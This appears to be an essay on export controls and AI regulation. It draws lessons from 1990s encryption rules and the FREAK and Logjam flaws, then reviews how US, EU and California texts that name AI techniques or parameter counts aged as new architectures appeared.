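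Bernstein's lawsuit also put pressure on the government. In April 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code, the readable form of a program, is speech under the First Amendment. An appeals panel ruled for Bernstein in May 1999, four months before the White House announced its change of policy. The appeals court later agreed to rehear the case but gave no final decision. *On 40-bit encryption* (Trei, 2014) quotes a forum comment suggesting that the government changed the rules to keep the case away from the Supreme Court. Participants interviewed by Jarvis and Martin disagreed about the rulings' influence. A former NSA technical director called them the main reason for the retreat on key escrow, while a White House official recalled that policy papers sent to the president never mentioned them.

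The case does help explain one part of the January 2000 rule, which let people publish source code on the internet without prior review if they told the government where to find it. Bernstein's argument was about publishing code, so this change addressed it directly. His argument had much less to do with sales of finished software, such as Microsoft selling to a German bank.

Trei, who took part in the key-breaking efforts, argues that they also mattered because they gave engineers undeniable proof to show their managers that the permitted keys were too weak. That seems to explain why customers rejected 40-bit products. But the government responded more slowly than Trei remembers, since more than a year passed between the French break and the offer of 56 bits. Commercial pressure was probably the main cause of the retreat. Foreign products and broken keys strengthened the companies' case,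 and the courts added a legal risk.

### The flaws that export-grade keys left behind

Web servers made in the 1990s had to work with both American browsers and the weaker versions sold abroad, so their developers included "export-grade" options with short keys. Many servers still supported those options long after the law stopped requiring them.

In March 2015 researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK (Factoring RSA Export Keys). An attacker who controlled part of the network, such as a public wireless connection, could alter a browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. A server that still supported this option replied with a 512-bit RSA key. The browser should have rejected the key because it had requested a stronger one, but a bug in several popular browsers let it through. The attacker could factor the key in several hours for about $100 of rented computing. Many servers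 used the same export key for a long time, so factoring it once let the attacker read or change many connections.

Logjam, which researchers disclosed in May 2015, used a similar trick against Diffie–Hellman, a method for agreeing on a shared key. This time the fault was in the protocol, so even a browser without bugs could be vulnerable. An attacker needed about a week of calculation for each 512-bit prime that servers used, and could then break individual connections in about a minute. Since 82% of vulnerable servers shared a single prime, one week's work exposed about 7% of the million most popular websites that used encryption.

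Both flaws appeared 15 years after the United States had lifted most of its restrictions, and they put Americans at risk along with the foreigners the policy had targeted. Lifting the restrictions did not remove the weak options from software that developers had written to comply with them.

### How far the precedent applies to AI

Snuffle and Rivest's method got round restrictions on a technique, much as evolution strategies or training on successful attempts could get round a ban on reinforcement learning (RL). The quantum-resistant ciphers illustrate a related problem, which is that a list can omit methods its drafters did not have in mind. Wassenaar's older approach controlled everything that was not exempt, so it would have covered those ciphers from the start, much as a rule allowing only approved AI training methods would cover an unfamiliar one.

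But within one cipher, a longer key takes longer to find by search, and anyone can calculate the difference. An architecture's name provides no such measure, because a student's tiny network and a frontier model can both be transformers. An American export control that named convolutional networks could not use that name to rank them by danger. A ban on an architecture therefore shares the encryption rules' weakness of depending on named techniques, but lacks the measurement that made those rules workable for a few years. Limits on training computation are a closer match for limits on key length.

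As computers got faster, 40-bit products became easier to break, so a fixed limit on key length gave users less protection over time, and customers complained. By contrast, a fixed limit on AI training becomes looser as algorithms improve. Companies would have little reason to complain about that, so regulators could not rely on public pressure to show that the limit was out of date.

Encryption controls could also succeed even if some people downloaded PGP, because the NSA benefited as long as most foreign messages stayed readable. A ban on superintelligence, however, could fail because of one developer. Five years of delay might still be valuable if researchers used the time to make AI safer, but a permanent ban would need far better compliance than the encryption rules achieved.

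In one respect, AI is easier for governments to control than encryption was. Anyone could carry an encryption program abroad on an ordinary-looking floppy disk, but training a frontier model currently takes a large data centre, which is much harder to hide. Governments lose this advantage when someone steals or publishes the model's weights, which are as easy to copy as PGP. They would also lack it with the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, which would need little compute.

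## What happened to laws that named AI techniques

After the encryption controls, governments began to name AI techniques in legal texts. These texts show how such wording ages, although none of them banned the development of frontier AI. The most specific, an American export control of January 2020, named a single architecture. Others listed families of techniques, or mentioned self-supervised learning and parameter counts.

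### The 2020 control on convolutional networks

A convolutional network is an architecture for data arranged in a grid, such as the pixels of an image. It slides small filters across the grid, using the same weights at every position. For example, if a row of six pixels has brightness 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and a filter subtracts each pixel from the next, the results are 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. The 1 marks the edge between dark and light, and it moves one pixel to the right if the edge does. Training finds useful filters, and a deep network stacks many layers of them, so later layers can respond to wings and even later ones to whole aircraft.

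The control appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020). This is the agency that ran the encryption controls under its old name, the Bureau of Export Administration. The control applied to software "specially designed" for training a "Deep Convolutional Neural Network" to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds, which are sets of measured positions like those a laser scanner produces. The software also had to meet all four of these conditions:

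1. It provides a graphical interface in which the user picks out objects, such as vehicles or houses, to collect positive and negative examples.
2. It makes the positive examples more alike by standardising their scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trains a deep convolutional network on the examples to detect the object.
4. It uses the trained network to find objects in imagery by matching their rotational pattern to that of the positive examples.

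Suppose an analyst who wants to find fighter aircraft in satellite pictures outlines 200 aircraft and 200 patches of empty tarmac. The program turns every aircraft to point north, makes them the same size and evens out the colours. It then trains a network on the examples and uses it to search new pictures. An American company needed a licence to export this program anywhere except Canada. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020), the company also needed a licence to show the source code to most foreign employees in the United States, even an employee who had written it.

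The law firm described the rule as the first export control on civilian technology with military uses to explicitly cover a kind of AI software. The Bureau did not say what threat prompted the rule. Its four conditions resemble a list of one product's features and may have started as one. Akin Gump notes that officials usually find candidates for this type of control when a company asks them how to classify a product.

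### Doing the same job outside the text

Software that failed any one of the four conditions was probably outside the control, according to WSGR's *Artificial Intelligence Software Controlled for Export Including to Foreign National Employees*. A company could therefore have sold the aircraft finder as a code library with no graphical interface. Selling the interface as a separate product would have been risky, because WSGR thought the control would probably cover pieces that together met all the conditions.

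The company could also have trained the network on copies of each aircraft turned to many angles, instead of turning every aircraft to point north. The network would learn to recognise aircraft in any position, but the program would no longer standardise the examples, so it would fail the second condition and probably the fourth.

Replacing the convolutional network was a third way out, and it became realistic within the year. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, October 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats them as a language model treats words. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, becomes a sequence of 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Attention lets every patch use information from every other patch from the first layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood.

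The best vision transformer classified 88.55% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test, about the same as the best convolutional network at 88.5%. The transformer's pre-training took roughly a fifth of the chip time. But a convolutional network has assumptions about images built into every layer, such as the importance of nearby pixels, while a vision transformer has to learn most of them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that vision transformers did a few percentage points worse than comparable convolutional networks after training on 1.3 million images, and caught up only after training on 14 million to 300 million. A small mapping company could not have trained a good vision transformer from scratch, although it could have fine-tuned one of the models the researchers released.

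By August 2022, with the control still in force, vision transformers were doing the job it described. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Plain Vision Transformer Towards Remote Sensing Foundation Model*, pre-trained two models of about 100 million parameters on roughly a million aerial and satellite pictures. They replaced full attention with attention inside windows that the model can move, resize and rotate to fit an object. On DOTA, a test of finding objects at any angle in aerial images, they scored 81.24%, higher than any earlier system. The model handled rotation itself, so nobody had to standardise the examples first.

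Such a model may still have been covered, because the control did not define "deep convolutional neural network". A vision transformer first multiplies every image patch by the same weights, which is mathematically a single convolution. One such layer hardly makes a deep convolutional network, but one of the two models Wang and colleagues trained has convolutional branches alongside its attention layers. A court would have had to decide how much convolution brought a model under the control, just as it would have to decide how much attention makes a hybrid model a transformer under a law that named transformers.

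The same vagueness could have made the control too broad. SPIE, a professional society for optics, warned in *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* that it might cover software for self-driving cars, which also build maps from images and laser scans. Akin Gump asked whether "geospatial" could even include a panoramic video from a phone that records its location. The control worried companies that had nothing to do with spy satellites, even though someone who read its conditions closely could easily design around it.

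No company is known to have redesigned a product to escape the export control. The 2022 models came from researchers at Chinese and Australian institutions, who were not exporting an American product. The models show that a substitute existed, and they support SPIE's point that countries outside the Wassenaar Arrangement might already have had comparable technology.

The American company Esri sells ArcGIS Pro, a mapping program that lets users train many kinds of object detector, including convolutional ones such as YOLOv3 (Esri, *Deep learning models*). Esri's *Software Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) Matrix* (July 2025) puts the program in EAR99, the category for items subject to the export regulations but not on the control list. Because of its date, the matrix does not show how Esri classified the program in 2021. A product like this could also have been outside the control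 from the start because it did not standardise rotation.

### How the control ended

The control belonged to a temporary class that lasts one year unless the Bureau of Industry and Security renews it. The Bureau can renew it only if the government has proposed the same control to its international partners, in this case the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The United States made the proposal on time, but Wassenaar did not meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, so the Bureau's *Technical Amendments to the Export Administration Regulations* (2021) extended the control to January 2022. Wassenaar's discussions in 2021 were too limited to settle the matter, and the Bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the control again, to 6 January 2023. Any further extension required a senior official to determine, in a published notice, that national security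 or foreign policy justified it.

The control appears to have lapsed on 6 January 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, as updated in January 2025, still gives that date for the software's move to EAR99 and lists no amendments after January 2022. CustomsMobile's copy of the supplement, checked in June 2026, shows nothing newer. The software's entry remains in the table, but that does not necessarily mean the control is still in force, because the table also retains an entry for an X-ray-resistant epoxy whose date passed in 2016.

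The Bureau never changed the four conditions, even though the vision transformer appeared before the first renewal. In both renewals, it discussed the delays at Wassenaar but did not mention new architectures or evasion, so the most likely reason the control ended is that the proposal stalled. If Wassenaar had adopted the proposal in 2022, its members would have accepted wording that newer research had already made outdated.

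### The 2018 list of emerging technologies

The Bureau had earlier considered much broader controls. In November 2018 it asked for comments on 14 categories of emerging technology, including AI (ArentFox Schiff's *Commerce Department Requests Public Comments for Emerging Technologies’ Export Controls*). The AI category included neural networks, deep learning, and "evolution and genetic computation" (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Emerging Technologies Expected from New Process* (2018)). It also included reinforcement learning, applications such as computer vision and speech recognition, and AI chips.

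This list would have covered new architectures. A transformer is a neural network, and so is every system that has led the field since. A developer who replaced RL with evolution strategies would still have been using a listed technique. The list gave "brain modelling" as an example of neural networks, so it might have covered the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects. But it would also have covered a spam filter or a student's program for reading handwritten digits.

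That breadth did little harm in a request for comments but would have made a very bad export control. The request was supposed to lead to new entries on the control list, according to the Benton Institute's *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*. Akin Gump recalls years of speculation about sweeping government restrictions on AI. No general control on neural networks, evolutionary computation or reinforcement learning followed. The Bureau issued the narrow geospatial rule under an older power that let it act without first publishing a proposal.

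In January 2025, the Bureau wrote a much broader control on AI models, which it defined by training computation instead of technique. The rule covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

### The European Union's list

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft defined an AI system as software developed with at least one technique from a list, Annex I, that could produce outputs such as predictions or decisions for goals set by people. The annex had three groups:

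- machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning
- logic- and knowledge-based approaches, including expert systems
- statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

The Commission wanted the definition to be "as technology neutral and future proof as possible" and included the list of techniques to give companies certainty. It would have had the power to add similar techniques without a new law.

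ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and Annex I covered it. The annex did not mention self-supervised learning, which had produced most of the model's abilities, but the word "including" meant that the first group was not limited to its examples. But the draft's heaviest duties depended on a system's intended purpose, such as screening job applicants, and a general-purpose model had no single purpose, so legislators added duties for general-purpose models.

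EU lawmakers dropped the list because it covered too much. It included search, optimisation and statistical methods, some more than a century old, so it could apply to a delivery company's route planner or an insurer's spreadsheet. National governments wanted a definition that separated AI from ordinary software. In December 2022 the Council of the EU, which represents them, deleted the annex containing the list and limited the definition to machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The European Parliament preferred wording close to that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the final Act of 2024 follows that approach.

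The final definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system with some autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Only the preamble mentions techniques, listing machine learning and logic-based approaches as ways to enable inference. The definition would cover a system trained with evolution strategies, and almost certainly one that copied the brain's learning algorithm.

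The Commission still had to explain what "infers" means. In its guidelines of February 2025, it did so largely by returning to techniques, with examples that now included self-supervised learning, but it declined to give a complete list. The guidelines also exclude some systems from the definition, such as a chess program that searches through moves using rules its programmers wrote. That program would have counted as AI under Annex I because it uses search.

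The guidelines also exclude some uses of linear regression, on the grounds that they do only basic data processing. That boundary is hard to defend technically, since regression learns from data, as do the systems the Act covers. The Commission can revise the guidelines much more easily than the Act can be amended, but they are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on the definition's meaning. A company near the boundary therefore has less certainty than it would have had under the annex.

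### Self-supervision and parameter counts

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by how developers make it. Such a model learns from broad data, "generally uses self-supervision", and has "at least tens of billions of parameters". It is also useful in many contexts and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

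The word "generally" meant that self-supervision was not required, so a dangerous model trained in some other way could still have qualified. The number of parameters was a strict requirement, and it soon became outdated. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, along with smaller models trained to imitate R1's answers. One of them, with 7 billion parameters, solved 55.5% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics contest on the first attempt, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 9.3%. A model far too small to meet the definition could therefore outperform a leading system at difficult reasoning. This does not show that a dangerous model escaped the definition, because skill at contest mathematics is not a security risk.

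President Trump revoked the order the same day, as part of a wider reversal of Biden's policies. The parameter count had made little practical difference by then, because the order's interim reporting rule used training compute instead.

The EU's AI Act relies less on technique. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many different tasks, "including where" its developer trained it with self-supervision at scale. The preamble adds that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained this way on a lot of data, should count as general. Neither passage excludes models trained by other methods.

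In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that replaced the parameter count with a working test based on compute. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token, so a model with a billion parameters would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Instella-MoE used 2.8 billion parameters for each of its 7.1 trillion training tokens, which by the same rule is about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, just above the threshold.

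This test would be less reliable for a new paradigm. A system that learned from video and produced only robot movements would not meet it, however much computation its training took. The guidelines allow for exceptions, since the Act's definition still applies to any model that is general enough, but somebody would first have to notice that the system was general. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the Act that dealt mainly with deadlines and administrative duties and left both definitions unchanged.

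California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, does not define the models it covers by technique. A "foundation model" under the law is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It becomes a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The law mentions reinforcement learning only to include its computation in that total, along with fine-tuning. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold by moving work from pre-training to reinforcement learning.

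Capable models can still fall below the threshold. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token. The same rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. DeepSeek released R1 eight months before the governor signed SB 53. The law requires a state department to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

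### Which rules were escaped

| Text | Date | Technique or model feature named | First important system outside it for that reason | Time elapsed | What happened to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US list of emerging technologies | November 2018 | Neural networks, evolutionary computation, RL and others | None | – | Never became a general control |
| US geospatial control | January 2020 | Deep convolutional networks | Vision transformer, October 2020 | 9 months | Renewed twice unchanged, then lapsed in January 2023 |
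| Draft EU AI Act, Annex I | April 2021 | Machine learning, logic-based and statistical methods | None | – | Replaced by a definition based on inference |
| US executive order | October 2023 | Self-supervision (as a description), tens of billions of parameters | DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, January 2025 | 15 months | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | June 2024 | Self-supervision (as an example), a billion parameters (in the preamble) | None | – | Guidelines added a compute test in July 2025 |
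| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | None required | None | – | In force, with yearly reviews from 2027 |

New systems made two of the six texts outdated, the geospatial control and the executive order, but both ended for other reasons. The control expired, and a new government revoked the order. Annex I and the 2018 list instead covered too much. The EU added its rules on general-purpose models because the draft had tied its main duties to a system's purpose. That would have been a problem whatever techniques the annex listed.

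The lack of known evasion is weak evidence that developers would not try to get round a method-defined ban. The geospatial control lasted three years, affected only exports and allowed companies to apply for a licence, so few had much reason to redesign anything. A company that faced a ban on its most profitable models would have a far stronger motive to look for a substitute. The vision transformer's appearance nine months into the control is more informative, because its inventors were trying to build a better image classifier and had no need to get round a law.

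The texts that new methods did not escape either covered nearly all of AI or named techniques only as examples, using words such as "including". Such wording works when a definition only decides who must file reports or follow safety procedures. A criminal ban needs more precise wording, because developers who could go to prison must be able to tell which methods are illegal, and prosecutors would struggle to enforce a law against models that "generally" use self-supervision.
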